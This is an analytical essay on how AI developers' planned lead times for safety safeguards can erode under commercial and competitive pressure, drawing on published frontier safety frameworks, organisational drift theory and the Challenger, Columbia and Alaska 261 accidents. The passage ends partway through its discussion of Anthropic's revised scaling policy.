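# How planned lead times for AI safeguards shrink under commercial and competitive pressure

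## What a safeguard lead time is and how it can shrink

A safeguard lead time is the time between the start of work on a protective measure for an AI model and the date by which that measure has to work. It matters because the largest AI developers have said publicly that certain protections will be working before their models can do certain dangerous things, such as helping a person with basic scientific training make a biological weapon. These protections take months to build and test, and nobody knows exactly when a model will gain a dangerous ability, so a developer that intends to keep its word has to start early and leave spare time. As a release date gets closer, it becomes tempting to use up that spare time, and the developer that set it aside usually also decides whether to use it.

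### Thresholds, safeguards and the order they come in

Developers make these promises in safety frameworks, documents they each write and publish to state which model capabilities require which safeguards. The usual form is an if-then rule: if a model can do X, the company must have protections Y in place before it releases the model or, in the worst cases, before it develops the model any further. X is called the capability threshold, and Y is the safeguard standard, which sets out what the protections have to achieve, such as which kinds of attacker they must stop. The protections vary a good deal. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, lists sealed-off environments for models under research, close monitoring when the company's own staff use a model, and defences against misuse once the public has it.

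The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, applies this rule to three areas (biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement), with two thresholds in each, High and Critical. A model is High in biology if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools that existed in 2021. OpenAI must then have safeguards against misuse before it releases the model, and security controls while the model is still in development. If a model is Critical, for instance because it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new agent, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would be adequate. So the deadline for a safeguard is sometimes the model's release and sometimes much earlier, when the ability appears in training.

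Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023. Anthropic (2026) lists eight versions, the latest being 3.3 from May 2026. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, also lists a version 3.4 in its index, *Published company policies*. OpenAI followed with its own framework in December 2023. Google published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024 and had reached version 3.1 by April 2026, according to Google DeepMind's *The Frontier Safety Framework*. In April 2026, Meta replaced its Frontier AI Framework with the Advanced AI Scaling Framework, described in Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026).

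Smaller developers have frameworks too. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to write one, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve published policies. Only nine of them had capability thresholds, and a slightly different nine had conditions for halting a release, so a company can have a safety framework without having made the full if-then promise.

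The company itself decides when the "if" is true and when the "then" is satisfied. The Frontier Model Forum's *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks*, a survey by an industry body whose members include the four companies above, treats these as two judgements, first whether a model has crossed a capability threshold and then whether the safeguards make it acceptable to release or train further. A readiness declaration is a favourable answer to either question. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, the company's leadership approves or rejects it, and a board committee oversees the decision.

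### The month-12 example

Suppose a developer forecasts that its models will reach a threshold in month 12 of a plan. The safeguard takes six months to build, and the developer wants three months in reserve. Counting back from month 12, work has to start in month 3 and should finish in month 9. The lead time is the whole nine months from month 3 to month 12. The margin, or buffer, is the part held in reserve:

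margin = month the capability arrives − month the safeguard is ready = 12 − 9 = 3

The work then slips by three months, so the safeguard will be ready in month 12, and the capability arrives a month early, in month 11. The margin is now 11 − 12 = −1, so for one month the developer has a model with the dangerous ability and no finished protection. The slip alone would have left a margin of zero, and the early arrival alone a margin of two months.

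The six months of building time is realistic. In October 2024 Anthropic wrote that its teams were already building the misuse protections for ASL-3, its name for a stricter set of security and misuse safeguards. The plan had four layers, including classifiers (separate models that screen requests and answers) and a procedure for quickly patching new jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model past its restrictions. When Anthropic activated ASL-3 in May 2025, the work had been under way for more than seven months.

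Notice of the capability can be much shorter than that. By 18 August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* had reported preliminary evidence from the previous several weeks that an upcoming model, Astra, might be Critical in cybersecurity. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concluded that Astra was Critical, the first OpenAI model to get that designation. A few weeks' warning is little use for a safeguard that takes six months. The start date therefore has to be based on a forecast made well before any test gives an alarming result. The margin is needed because forecasts are often wrong.

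Some of the frameworks have a version of this built in. OpenAI uses its High threshold for AI self-improvement partly to prepare for its Critical threshold. By the time a model reaches High, OpenAI expects to have made significant progress on the larger investments that Critical will require. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets "alert thresholds" below its real ones, so that an alarm goes off before a model can cross the real threshold between two full assessments. Google calls the distance its safety buffer. (Anthropic's first RSP had a buffer too, measured in computing power instead of months.) Google may test more often, or move the alert threshold, if progress is so fast that the buffer is no longer adequate. It may also move the alert threshold after a model has reached it, provided it judges that the risks are acceptable and the model is still far from the real threshold.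 Both provisions seem sensible, but the second could let the buffer shrink. Google adds that it may decide on specific safeguards only when a model reaches the threshold, which would leave no lead time for those safeguards.

Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) describes a plan that worked. In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of developing, by 1 January 2027, an internal method of finding jailbreaks at least as good as the combined efforts of the outsiders it pays to look for them. It had only "moderate confidence" that it would succeed, but it finished on 6 October, nearly three months early. However, Anthropic had chosen the deadline itself, and no particular capability was due to arrive on that date. Meeting a calendar deadline is easier to verify than finishing before a capability arrives, but it is weaker evidence that the protection came in time.

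### Using a margin and cutting it

In the example, the margin disappears completely, although nobody has done anything wrong up to month 11. The developer set aside three months in case the work ran late or the forecast was wrong, and both happened. The margin served its purpose by reducing a four-month problem to a one-month problem.

Erosion is the loss of margin through a decision. The same developer might see in month 3 that a product launch needs the engineers, and start the safeguard in month 5 with one month of reserve instead of three. Or it might keep the plan but lend half the team to the launch halfway through, delaying the work by three months. In the second case, the dates are the same as in the original example, even though the margin was lost through a decision. Telling the two apart requires a record of who decided what and why, and most of that record is inside the companies.

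The published frameworks help only a little here. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assessed twelve of them and found the commitments vague enough that it is hard to tell whether a company has kept them. A company that adopted every leading practice among its peers would score 54% on the study's scale, three times the current median.

### The developer's choices at month 11

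By month 11, the model is finished and has the ability described in the threshold, but the safeguard needs another month. The developer can wait. If it wants neither to wait nor to break its own rule openly, it can erode the lead time in one of three ways: redefining the threshold, dropping the buffer or declaring readiness early.

Redefining the threshold can restore the margin on paper without reducing exposure, the time during which outsiders can use the ability it originally covered without the finished safeguard. Suppose the developer rewrites the threshold to describe a more demanding ability, which its forecasters expect in month 15. The formula now gives a margin of 15 − 12 = 3 months, which is the full reserve. But the model released in month 11 has the same abilities as before, and the safeguard still won't work until month 12. The release produces one month of exposure under either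 threshold, though it would have broken a rule only under the old one. Exposure can even grow, because nothing now obliges the developer to switch the safeguard on before month 15.

Rewriting the threshold is justified if the old one described an ability that was never dangerous. In that case there was no real exposure, and the rewrite corrects a mistake. One way to judge is to ask whether the developer would have made the same change if the safeguard had been ready in month 9, as planned.

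Dropping the buffer can shorten the lead time because tests rarely show the exact month in which a model crosses a threshold. A developer with a buffer treats a model that is close to the threshold as if it had already crossed. Without the buffer, only a clear crossing counts, so a model that has crossed but has ambiguous test results can be released as one that is merely close. For example, when Anthropic decided in February 2026 that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was below a threshold for automating AI research, it added that confidently ruling out a crossing was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like.

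In an early readiness declaration, the developer decides in month 11, without changing the threshold or the buffer, that the model falls short of the threshold or that the safeguard is good enough without its last month of work. The second claim may be partly true, since an unfinished safeguard will stop some attackers. The remaining exposure depends on what the last month was going to fix. If the remaining work was mostly minor improvements, the declaration may be correct.

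| Decision in month 11 | Release | Margin on paper | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay the release | Month 12 | −1 month | None |
| Redefine the threshold (new forecast: month 15) | Month 11 | 3 months | 1 month or more |
| Drop the buffer | Month 11 | None required | 1 month |
| Declare readiness | Month 11 | 0 | Up to 1 month |

The table is based on the assumption that the danger begins at release, but for a Critical threshold like OpenAI's it begins earlier. Delaying the launch would not remove the danger if staff kept training and using the model.

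### Where the pressure comes from

Waiting takes only a month in the example, but a month is a long delay for a leading developer, partly because launches are so frequent. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it could develop and deploy better models "more often than ever", and that it needed tests suited to the faster pace. When launches come closer together, a safeguard that takes six months spans more of them, and at each one people can question again whether the reserve is necessary.

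Delaying a model also puts revenue at risk, because customers may leave for a rival's newer one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the company's stock market filing, reports that Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $5.6 billion a month. That was 45% more than the quarter before, but he still called it poor growth, in a period when Anthropic had struggled against OpenAI and others. A month's delay would not forfeit the whole $5.6 billion, since older models would go on selling. But customers can cut their usage relatively quickly, as Mills (2026) notes in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, while the company has $750 billion in computing commitments, some of them payable whatever the demand. With $131 billion in hand, by Mowshowitz's count, Anthropic could survive a month's delay, but it could lose its place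 in the market.

Finished safeguards can also take a lot of computing power to run. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%, overhead that a rival without such monitoring avoids.

The companies are fairly open about the rivalry. In a risk factor that Mills quotes, Anthropic told prospective investors that its success depends largely on having the best models, and that capabilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures. This is the same kind of shortfall as the one in month 11. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, calls the commercial race to the bottom "very real". He also argues that good practice spreads through competition for staff and customers, and says that Anthropic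 has many times given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission.

The effect of investor pressure is less clear. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) describes the company as a public benefit corporation, which must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of the people it affects and its stated public purpose. A company controlled by the co-founders holds 50.1% of the votes on matters put to stockholders, and a trust of financially disinterested trustees can elect most of the board, so outside shareholders can't simply vote for a faster launch. They can sell their shares, however, and a falling share price makes it more expensive to raise money. On 30 November 2026, eleven days after its shares began trading, Anthropic said it would delay training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training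 of its latest AI model over safety concerns*), but the shares rose on the news (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). One such reaction is limited evidence, but it counts against the assumption that delays always lower a company's share price.

There are three views about how the pressure leads to a smaller margin. The first is that an organisation drifts towards an unsafe limit, as in some well-studied industrial accidents, through many decisions that each look reasonable at the time, without anyone choosing to give up safety. The second is that many of the changes that look like erosion are corrections to rules that did not work, because developers wrote the first frameworks before they had much experience of building the safeguards or running the tests. The third is that competition prevents any developer from keeping a margin that its rivals do not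 keep. Several developers have acknowledged this in their frameworks, with clauses that let them lower their requirements if a competitor goes ahead without comparable safeguards.

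## The view that margins drift, as in Challenger and Columbia

Safety researchers use "drift" to mean the loss of a safety margin through many small, reasonable-looking decisions made under ordinary pressure to save time and money. They developed the idea from accidents involving ferries, aircraft tails and rocket seals, long before AI developers had safety frameworks, so the evidence for it comes from outside AI.

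### Rasmussen's three boundaries

The usual starting point is a diagram in Jens Rasmussen's *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997), which shows an organisation's daily work as movement inside a space with three edges. One edge is economic failure, where the work costs too much for the organisation to survive. Another is unacceptable workload, where staff have more to do than they can manage or will put up with. The third is the boundary of acceptable performance. Beyond it, the work no longer functions as it should, and an accident may follow if the crossing can't be reversed.

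Inside the space, people have considerable freedom. No instruction covers every situation, and Rasmussen notes that even nuclear power operators repeatedly modify theirs, often for sensible reasons. He compared this experimentation to Brownian motion, the random jostling of molecules in a gas, which on its own would not move the organisation in any particular direction. But managers reward changes that save money, to avoid economic failure, and staff look for changes that save effort, to avoid overwork. These changes tend to stick, and both pressures move the organisation towards the boundary of acceptable performance. Safety campaigns push the other way, but only while someone keeps them going.

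A small calculation (not Rasmussen's) illustrates why this is hard to notice early. Suppose each change moves working practice one unit at random, either towards the boundary or away from it, and cost pressure adds a tenth of a unit towards the boundary. After n changes, the random movement is typically √n units and the drift is 0.1n. After 25 changes, that is 5 units of random movement and 2.5 of drift, so anyone looking at the record could reasonably attribute the movement to chance. After 400 changes, the random movement is about 20 units and the drift is 40.

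The individual decisions look sound because each person sees only some of them. Rasmussen's example is the ferry that capsized at Zeebrugge in 1987. The shipyard had added equipment, truck companies routinely overloaded their vehicles, and the ferry carried too many passengers, all of which made it less stable. The ferry company had also transferred it to Zeebrugge, where the berth was different, and the crew was working under time pressure. The safety of each choice depended on the others, but the people who made them worked in separate departments and companies.

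Backup protections make the problem worse. If a system has several layers of defence, breaking one has no visible effect because the others still hold, so people get no warning. Rasmussen expected the layers to decay together wherever cost pressure dominates. Eventually almost anything can set off an accident, and preventing one particular slip would probably only delay it until another occurred.

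Rasmussen's diagram has a second line inside the real safety boundary, marking where people perceive the boundary to be. *Transgressing the boundaries*, a post about the model on the software engineering blog Surfing Complexity, explains that the second line is there because nobody knows exactly where the real boundary is. People therefore can't see how much distance is left. Rasmussen concluded that working close to a known boundary may be safer than demanding a very large margin, because excessive margins are "likely to deteriorate in unpredictable ways under pressure". People also adapt to extra protection by using it up, and he cites the effects of radar on ships and anti-lock brakes on cars.

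In 2021, researchers turned the diagram into a system dynamics model, a set of equations for quantities that influence one another over time. They assumed the forces Rasmussen had described and let the boundary of acceptable performance itself shift under pressure for better results. In various scenarios, the simulated organisation behaved as he had said it would and ended up working at very high risk of a catastrophic failure. So the argument is coherent, since those pressures, if they exist, are enough to produce drift. But the modellers assumed the pressures, so we can't use the simulation to measure how strong they are in any real company.

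### An interval that grew from 300 hours to 2,550

Alaska Airlines flight 261 crashed into the Pacific in 2000 after a part in its tail failed. A nut that moved up and down a long screw held the horizontal tail at the right angle, and the nut's thread wore out because it didn't get enough grease. In *Why we need new accident models*, Dekker traced how the time between greasings had grown.

| Year | Schedule for greasing the screw | Flight hours between greasings |
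|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960s | Manufacturer's recommendation | 300 to 350 |
| 1985 | Every second B check, at 350 hours each | 700 |
| 1987 | Every second B check, now at 500 hours each | 1,000 |
| 1988 | Every eighth A check, at 125 hours each | 1,000 |
| 1991 | Every eighth A check, now at 150 hours each | 1,200 |
| 1994 | Every eighth A check, now at 200 hours each | 1,600 |
| 1996 | Every eight months, with no limit on hours | About 2,550 |

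The greasing interval grew to more than eight times its starting length, although no single step after 1985 increased it by more than about 60%. Several of the steps changed the timing of a general check, and the greasing moved with it. Committees of regulators, manufacturers and airlines worked out the standards, and according to Dekker, nobody broke a rule.

The airline had a second protection, a test of how much play had developed between the nut and the screw. The manufacturer recommended it every 3,600 hours. Alaska's major checks came every 2,500 hours, sooner than the test was needed, so in 1985 the airline moved the test to every second check. This stretched the interval to 5,000 hours, longer than the manufacturer recommended, and by 1996 it was about 9,550. Frequent tests would have made less greasing less risky, and vice versa, but Alaska cut back on both over the same eleven years.

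Dekker attributes this drift to an imbalance in feedback. An airline that stretches an interval can measure its savings within weeks, but it can't measure how much safety it has given up, and every uneventful flight seems to confirm that the change was harmless. Each new interval then becomes the baseline for the next extension. Reporting systems don't catch this drift. Before 1985, missing a 2,500-hour test might have counted as an incident, but by 1996 the approved interval was nearly four times as long, so going 2,500 hours without a test was no longer reportable.

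### How NASA came to accept damaged seals

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had burned through a joint in one of the two booster rockets because the rubber-like O-rings that sealed it had failed. NASA had known for years that gas was eroding the O-rings. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident's *An Accident Rooted in History* describes how NASA and the booster's manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, at first did not see that the joint was faulty, then left it unrepaired, and finally accepted the danger of flying with it. The Commission concluded that managers under schedule pressure had broken their own rules to launch on time.

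NASA formally recognized the danger of the joint but kept flying without fixing it. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident records that from December 1982 the O-rings had a Criticality 1 rating, for parts with no backup whose failure could destroy the vehicle. In July 1985, after erosion of a secondary ring indicated that the primary one had failed, NASA imposed a launch constraint, a term that suggests an order not to fly. The manager of the booster project then waived it before each remaining flight up to Challenger.

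The sociologist Diane Vaughan spent about ten years on the case. In *Theorizing disaster* (2004), she recalls expecting to write about misconduct and choosing three of the most controversial rule violations to study closely. In the thirteenth month, she discovered that the supposed violations complied with NASA's rules. A launch constraint, for instance, triggered an extra review. A waiver was a signed document allowing an exception once engineers had completed that review, but the Commission had taken "waive" to mean "ignore".

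Vaughan went through the booster decisions in order and found that the same sequence kept recurring. A shuttle came back with damaged O-rings, and engineers saw the damage as a sign of possible danger. They analysed it, decided the joint could tolerate it, and redefined it as an acceptable risk. The first such decision set a numerical standard for erosion, and after the next flight succeeded, that decision became a precedent for flying with damage again. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance, in which a group comes to treat as normal something it once took as a warning. Engineers did try to fix the joint, adding heat-resistant putty, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. Because the shuttle kept returning, the fixes seemed to work.

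The warnings were also weaker at the time than they look now. Several flights without damage sometimes followed flights with it, which suggested that a repair had worked. Some damage had a cause that seemed unlikely to recur. Later, when damage was frequent, it was too familiar to alarm anyone. Reviews before each launch should have caught the pattern, but doubts were lost as the reviews moved up from level to level. The reviews began at the lowest level with thick packets of charts and day-long arguments, and had shrunk to two pages and ten minutes by the top.

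Money played a part in this, but less directly than in the Commission's account. Congress and the White House had cut NASA's budget at the start of the shuttle programme, and NASA's leaders promised more launches to keep their funding. People at the agency then needed a strong technical reason to spend time and money on a redesign. One booster manager told Vaughan that he had spent far more time on the parachutes than on the joints. If the parachutes failed, the boosters sank and NASA had to pay for new ones, whereas eroded O-rings had no serious economic consequences.

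Several of her findings count against greed as a simple explanation. Engineers and managers jointly made the decisions to fly, and the engineers who opposed the final launch had prepared the earlier risk assessments themselves. NASA was also willing to delay launches. Challenger's last flight had already been delayed three times and the flight before it seven times, and the same booster engineers had once caused a two-month delay. Roger Boisjoly, the engineer who had fought hardest against the launch, still disliked her account. "You make us sound like puppets," he told her. His objection has merit, because an explanation in which everyone conforms does little to explain why an engineer argued for stopping or why managers overruled him.

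### Feynman and the safety factor

The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, was less forgiving and criticized the reasoning itself. In an experiment, engineers had found that an O-ring failed only when they cut it one radius deep. On an earlier flight, gas had eroded a ring to a third of its radius, so NASA officials concluded that they had "a safety factor of three".

In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, Feynman answered with the example of a bridge. An engineer may design a bridge to hold three times its expected load, to allow for flaws in the material or unforeseen loads. If the expected load then cracks a beam a third of the way through, the design has failed, because the beam should not have cracked at all, and the bridge does not have a safety factor of three. Similarly, the O-rings were not designed to erode, so any erosion meant that something was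 happening which the engineers didn't understand. The engineers had a formula for predicting the depth of erosion, but they had fitted it to scattered data, and some points lay at twice the predicted value. If erosion predicted to reach a third of the radius reached two thirds instead, the supposed safety factor would fall from three to 1.5, before counting any other uncertainty.

He found the same thing in a part of the shuttle that hadn't failed. NASA at first planned to certify an engine for a given running time only after two sample engines had run twice as long without failure. Because it kept replacing parts, it began applying the rule to individual components. Then cracks appeared in the turbine blades, the earliest after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power. Keeping a factor of two would have meant a limit of about 690 seconds, but NASA set the limit at 1,375, the time of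 the earliest crack. Finally, it was argued that only complete fractures counted as failures, not cracks, and that by this definition no engine had ever failed.

Feynman conceded that this last step might be justified, since the cracks may have grown slowly enough for inspections to catch them. But each change made the next flight easier to certify. In terms of the month-11 example, NASA had dropped the buffer and then redefined the threshold.

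Feynman compared the repeated launches to Russian roulette. Vaughan objected that the phrase "acceptable risk", which had shocked Feynman, appeared in risk assessments throughout the shuttle programme because an official 1981 procedure required engineers to judge the risks that remained. I don't think their views contradict each other much.

Feynman was right that the argument for flying was bad, and Vaughan had good evidence that the people who made it believed it and were following procedure.

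### Columbia and the date that did not move

Vaughan ended her 1996 book by predicting another accident. On 1 February 2003, the shuttle Columbia broke up during re-entry. A piece of insulating foam from the external fuel tank had struck its left wing 81.9 seconds after liftoff. Columbia was the second shuttle lost in 113 flights, a rate of about 1 in 57. NASA's management had told Feynman the risk was 1 in 100,000. In a passage that Spaceflight Now published, the investigators called management practices as much a cause of the accident as the foam.

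The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) examined the schedule in unusual detail. In mid-2001 the International Space Station was late and over budget, and NASA hoped to win back the trust of Congress and the White House by launching a section called Node 2 on 19 February 2004. The date was realistic when NASA approved it. By late summer 2002, flights had been delayed but NASA had kept the date, which left ten flights to prepare and launch in less than 16 months. Headquarters sent managers a screensaver that counted down to the day. The two programme managers briefed the head of NASA every month, and typically more than half of their slides dealt with the margin left in the Node 2 schedule.

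The station manager's chart from December 2002 shows how managers responded as delivery of Node 2 to Kennedy Space Center slipped. After a slip of 1.75 months, they cut back the systems tests there. After a further slip of 3 months, they reduced testing again and ran jobs in parallel. After another of 1.25 months, they ran still more jobs in parallel and moved some testing to three shifts a day, with no margin remaining. On the shuttle side, managers had reduced some structural inspection requirements and deferred others, and they planned to have staff work through the winter holidays.

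These days of margin were built into the launch schedule to absorb late deliveries, not to give more time for finishing a safeguard. The trouble started when they ran out and managers cut tests and inspections to gain more days, which turned a shortage of time into a loss of safety margin. Even then, the managers did not expect to meet the official launch target of 19 February 2004. Their own estimate was between 19 March and 19 April.

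The original design required that the tank shed no debris, but debris had hit the shuttle on every flight, and over the years NASA came to treat the damage as a maintenance issue. In October 2002, a large piece of foam from the tank's bipod ramp struck a booster. NASA had classed every earlier known loss from that spot as an In-Flight Anomaly. This time managers assigned only an "action" to find the cause, due on 5 December, although the next launch was planned for 10 November. They later moved the due date past Columbia's flight too.

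At the review for the November launch, one argument for flying was that foam had caused no dangerous damage in 112 flights. That record is weaker evidence than it sounds, because even if the chance of such damage were 1 in 100 per flight, there would be about a 32% chance (0.99¹¹²) of 112 flights without it. The safety office also estimated a 99% chance that no foam would come off the same area. After the accident, the Board estimated that foam had come off the bipod ramp on about 10% of all missions.

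The date's influence on the foam decision is uncertain. Senior managers told the Board that there was no undue pressure, but the workforce said there was, and the Board believed the workforce. It was more cautious about the foam, writing only that the date "may well have subtly influenced" how managers handled it. One worker said of the pressure that "even though you don't want it to affect decision-making, it probably does". The Board also quoted Feynman, who wrote that when engineering can't keep up with a launch schedule, "the criteria are altered so that flights may still be certified in time".

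### Does the parallel hold for AI developers?

Some writers have already applied these ideas to AI. Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside used the Challenger accident to open the discussion of organisational risks in their 2023 overview of catastrophic AI risks. In 2025, the security researcher Johann Rehberger applied Vaughan's term to companies that come to trust the output of language models because nothing has gone badly wrong yet. Safeguard lead times were not their main subject, but the comparison is easy to extend to them. A release corresponds to a launch, and a readiness declaration to the review before it. Google allows itself to move an alert threshold after a model has reached it, if the risks seem acceptable, which is a little like a NASA waiver. If Vaughan is right about NASA, a developer could comply with its framework at every release and still lose its margin.

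But the evidence has a weakness even before it is applied to AI, because Rasmussen, Vaughan and Dekker all worked backwards from accidents. An airline that doubles a maintenance interval safely doesn't become a case study, so we can't learn from these cases how often relaxing a rule ends badly. Vaughan found the same bias in the Commission's work. Of the 15 working engineers on the teleconference before the launch, it called only the seven who had opposed launching to testify. *Drift into Failure, an obsolete Construct* (2018) also objects that such explanations assume people departed from a predefined rational course.

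That objection has more force for AI than for the shuttle. The O-ring design allowed no erosion, and engineers could measure how much there was. Alaska's mechanics measured wear in thousandths of an inch. A capability threshold is a conjecture about how much help from a model would be dangerous, made before any model could give that much help. If it was too low, raising it is a correction. Without some independent idea of where the danger begins, we can't treat a looser rule as evidence of drift.

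The parallel is also weaker because AI developers publish their safeguard policies. Anyone can compare the first version of Anthropic's RSP with the latest, while Alaska Airlines' mechanics were not required to record the wear they measured. A company that changes a threshold in one published step and gives its reasons may be making a bad policy decision, but this is hardly the unnoticed drift that Rasmussen described. The developers also acknowledge the pressure, as Anthropic did in its stock market filing, whereas NASA's senior managers denied it.

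I would not put too much weight on publication, however.

NASA also kept excellent records. Its waivers were signed, and the archive Vaughan used ran to more than 122,000 pages. But each review compared the latest damage with the precedent before it, and hardly anyone looked at the whole series. Developers also publish their thresholds more fully than their judgements about particular models. If drift is happening, it is more likely to be in those judgements, such as how much testing is enough or how ambiguous a result can be before it counts as crossing a threshold.

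In some ways drift would be harder to notice at an AI company than at NASA. NASA recovered the shuttle's boosters from the sea and could see the damage to their O-rings. A model released before its safeguard is finished leaves nothing comparable to inspect, and its developer may never learn that someone misused it. Developers do get some feedback (OpenAI set about rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach), but a period without known incidents is weak evidence of safety. Even if each release carried a 1 in 100 chance of disaster, a developer would have an 82% chance of making twenty releases without one. It would then have a clean record, which it might be tempted to use, as NASA was, to argue for relaxing its rules.

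An AI developer can also lose margin while keeping its testing and safeguards exactly as they are, because models become more capable and attackers find new jailbreaks. A shuttle joint of the same design, by contrast, faced much the same stresses in 1985 as in 1981. Writing about software systems in general, Krasnovsky (2026) notes in *Toward Operationalizing Rasmussen* that they change so quickly that a fixed monitoring scheme can be out of date before the rare event it was meant to catch. He adds that ordinary monitoring can confuse a safe trade-off with a build-up of risk.

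Even exact tests leave some room for a convenient reading, though less than ambiguous ones do. At its last test for wear, in 1997, the Alaska aircraft had 0.040 inches of play, the maximum permitted. The rules were unclear about what to do next, and there were no spare parts on site. Six days and several shift changes later, staff tested again, got a better result and returned the aircraft to service. A developer can likewise repeat an evaluation with different prompts or a different scoring method. There may be good technical reasons to do so, but a developer that reruns only the evaluations with unwelcome results will tend to overestimate how safe its models are.

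If drift explains AI developers' decisions, most changes should be small and in the same direction, and people should defend them by pointing to the previous change or to releases that went well. The changes should continue when the staff change, since Vaughan found that new people at NASA repeated their predecessors' decisions. An occasional delayed launch would be weak evidence against drift, because NASA often delayed launches while it was coming to accept the damage. Stronger evidence would be a developer tightening a rule after several uneventful releases, when the stricter rule would delay a model it wanted to ship.

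## The view that the revisions repair badly designed rules

Some of the people who designed the first safety frameworks now think several of their rules were bad. If they are right, a developer that drops such a rule gives up little protection, and may even gain some because its staff can stop working on a requirement that wasn't helping. On the drift view, a looser safety rule is a loss, but that is only correct if the old rule was good.

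The main test of this view is version 3.0 of Anthropic's RSP, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, defended it in his own name in the post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He had worked with METR on the original idea of such policies in 2023, before he joined Anthropic, so he was partly criticising his own work. He is not a neutral witness, though, because, as a commenter on the post noted, he stood to gain a fortune by marriage when Anthropic went public.

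### What version 3.0 changed

As late as version 2.2, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) opened with a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. This implied that Anthropic would pause if its safeguards were late. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) makes no such general promise. It separates what the company plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks every leading developer should do. Anthropic promises to argue for the industry-wide recommendations but does not promise to follow them alone. The entries for three of the policy's four thresholds are roughly as follows.

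| What the model can do | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the whole industry |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic scientific training make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep the ASL-3 protections, or better ones | Make a strong case that individuals and small teams can't do much more harm by using or stealing the model |
| Help expert teams make new weapons far deadlier than COVID-19 | Extend protections as strong as ASL-3 to more uses, and advise governments on detecting such threats | Make the same case for well-resourced attackers |
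| Dramatically speed up research, including AI research | Run experimental security projects, log all critical AI development and improve internal testing | Make the same case for top-tier states and for the company's own insiders |

For the first threshold, the plan and the recommendation are nearly the same, and Anthropic expects to meet both. For the other two, the recommendation includes measures that the plan does not, such as security strong enough to stop a state from stealing a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A thief who has the weights can run the model without any of the developer's safeguards. The old RSP required Anthropic to have this security before going past certain thresholds, but now Anthropic only recommends it. Version 3.0 also redefined the threshold for automating AI research.

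Two new kinds of document partly make up for the lost promise. The Frontier Safety Roadmap lists safety goals on which Anthropic will publicly grade itself, though it does not treat them as hard commitments. In the Risk Reports, due every three to six months, Anthropic explains how dangerous it thinks its models are and why it thinks the benefits justify going ahead. The reports also cover models that only its own staff use, if those pose significant extra risks. When the case for going ahead depends heavily on rivals' models being dangerous anyway, the board and the trust that elects most of its members must both approve the report. Anthropic has to get an outside review only if a model could greatly accelerate research and the published report leaves out information that a safety researcher would consider important.

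Anthropic kept the ASL-3 protections, so the change affected only safeguards that did not exist yet. State-proof security no longer has a deadline, so it no longer has a lead time or a margin either.

### Rules that nobody had tried to follow

Karnofsky begins his case by explaining how he and others chose the requirements. They asked what would keep risk low at each level of capability and wrote that down, without knowing whether a company could build it. He assumed that companies would object to anything impossible, and that people would find some way out if dangerous models came early and there was no regulation yet. He did not expect the first version to be so hard to revise.

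The thresholds were guesses too. Anthropic found them "far more ambiguous than we anticipated", because models clearly approached some of them and nobody could tell whether they had crossed them. The first RSP also required a buffer, a sixfold gap in computing power between Anthropic's tests and the next threshold. In October 2024, Anthropic admitted that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish that gap, and that its methods could not predict one with confidence. It replaced the figure with informal estimates. A developer loses little by dropping a number it can't measure, although it can also more easily adjust an informal estimate to suit itself.

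The argument also holds that some safeguards could not be ready in time. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that, within two years, the company would reach thresholds that called for state-proof security. Karnofsky saw no way to build it that fast except by pausing development, perhaps for years, or by restricting the models so heavily that the effect would be the same. As an invented example, suppose the capability arrives in month 24 and the security, started today, is ready in month 60. The margin is then 24 − 60 = −36 months, so there is no lead time for commercial pressure to erode.

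Anthropic's evidence for this is weaker than it looks. The company cites a report by RAND, an American research organisation, which describes Security Level 5 as "currently not possible". But Level 5 is meant to stop the top-priority operations of the most capable attackers, and Anthropic mostly recommends something like Level 4.

Oliver Habryka, a critic who helps run the forum LessWrong, provides better support. He had been telling Anthropic staff for years that they could not achieve security against state attackers and that the company would change the requirement before it had to meet it. He says in the comments that they told him he didn't know enough about security. His forecast was right, which supports Karnofsky's claim that the rule was unworkable, but Anthropic had heard the objection long before it acted on it.

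### Why a harsher penalty can make a rule weaker

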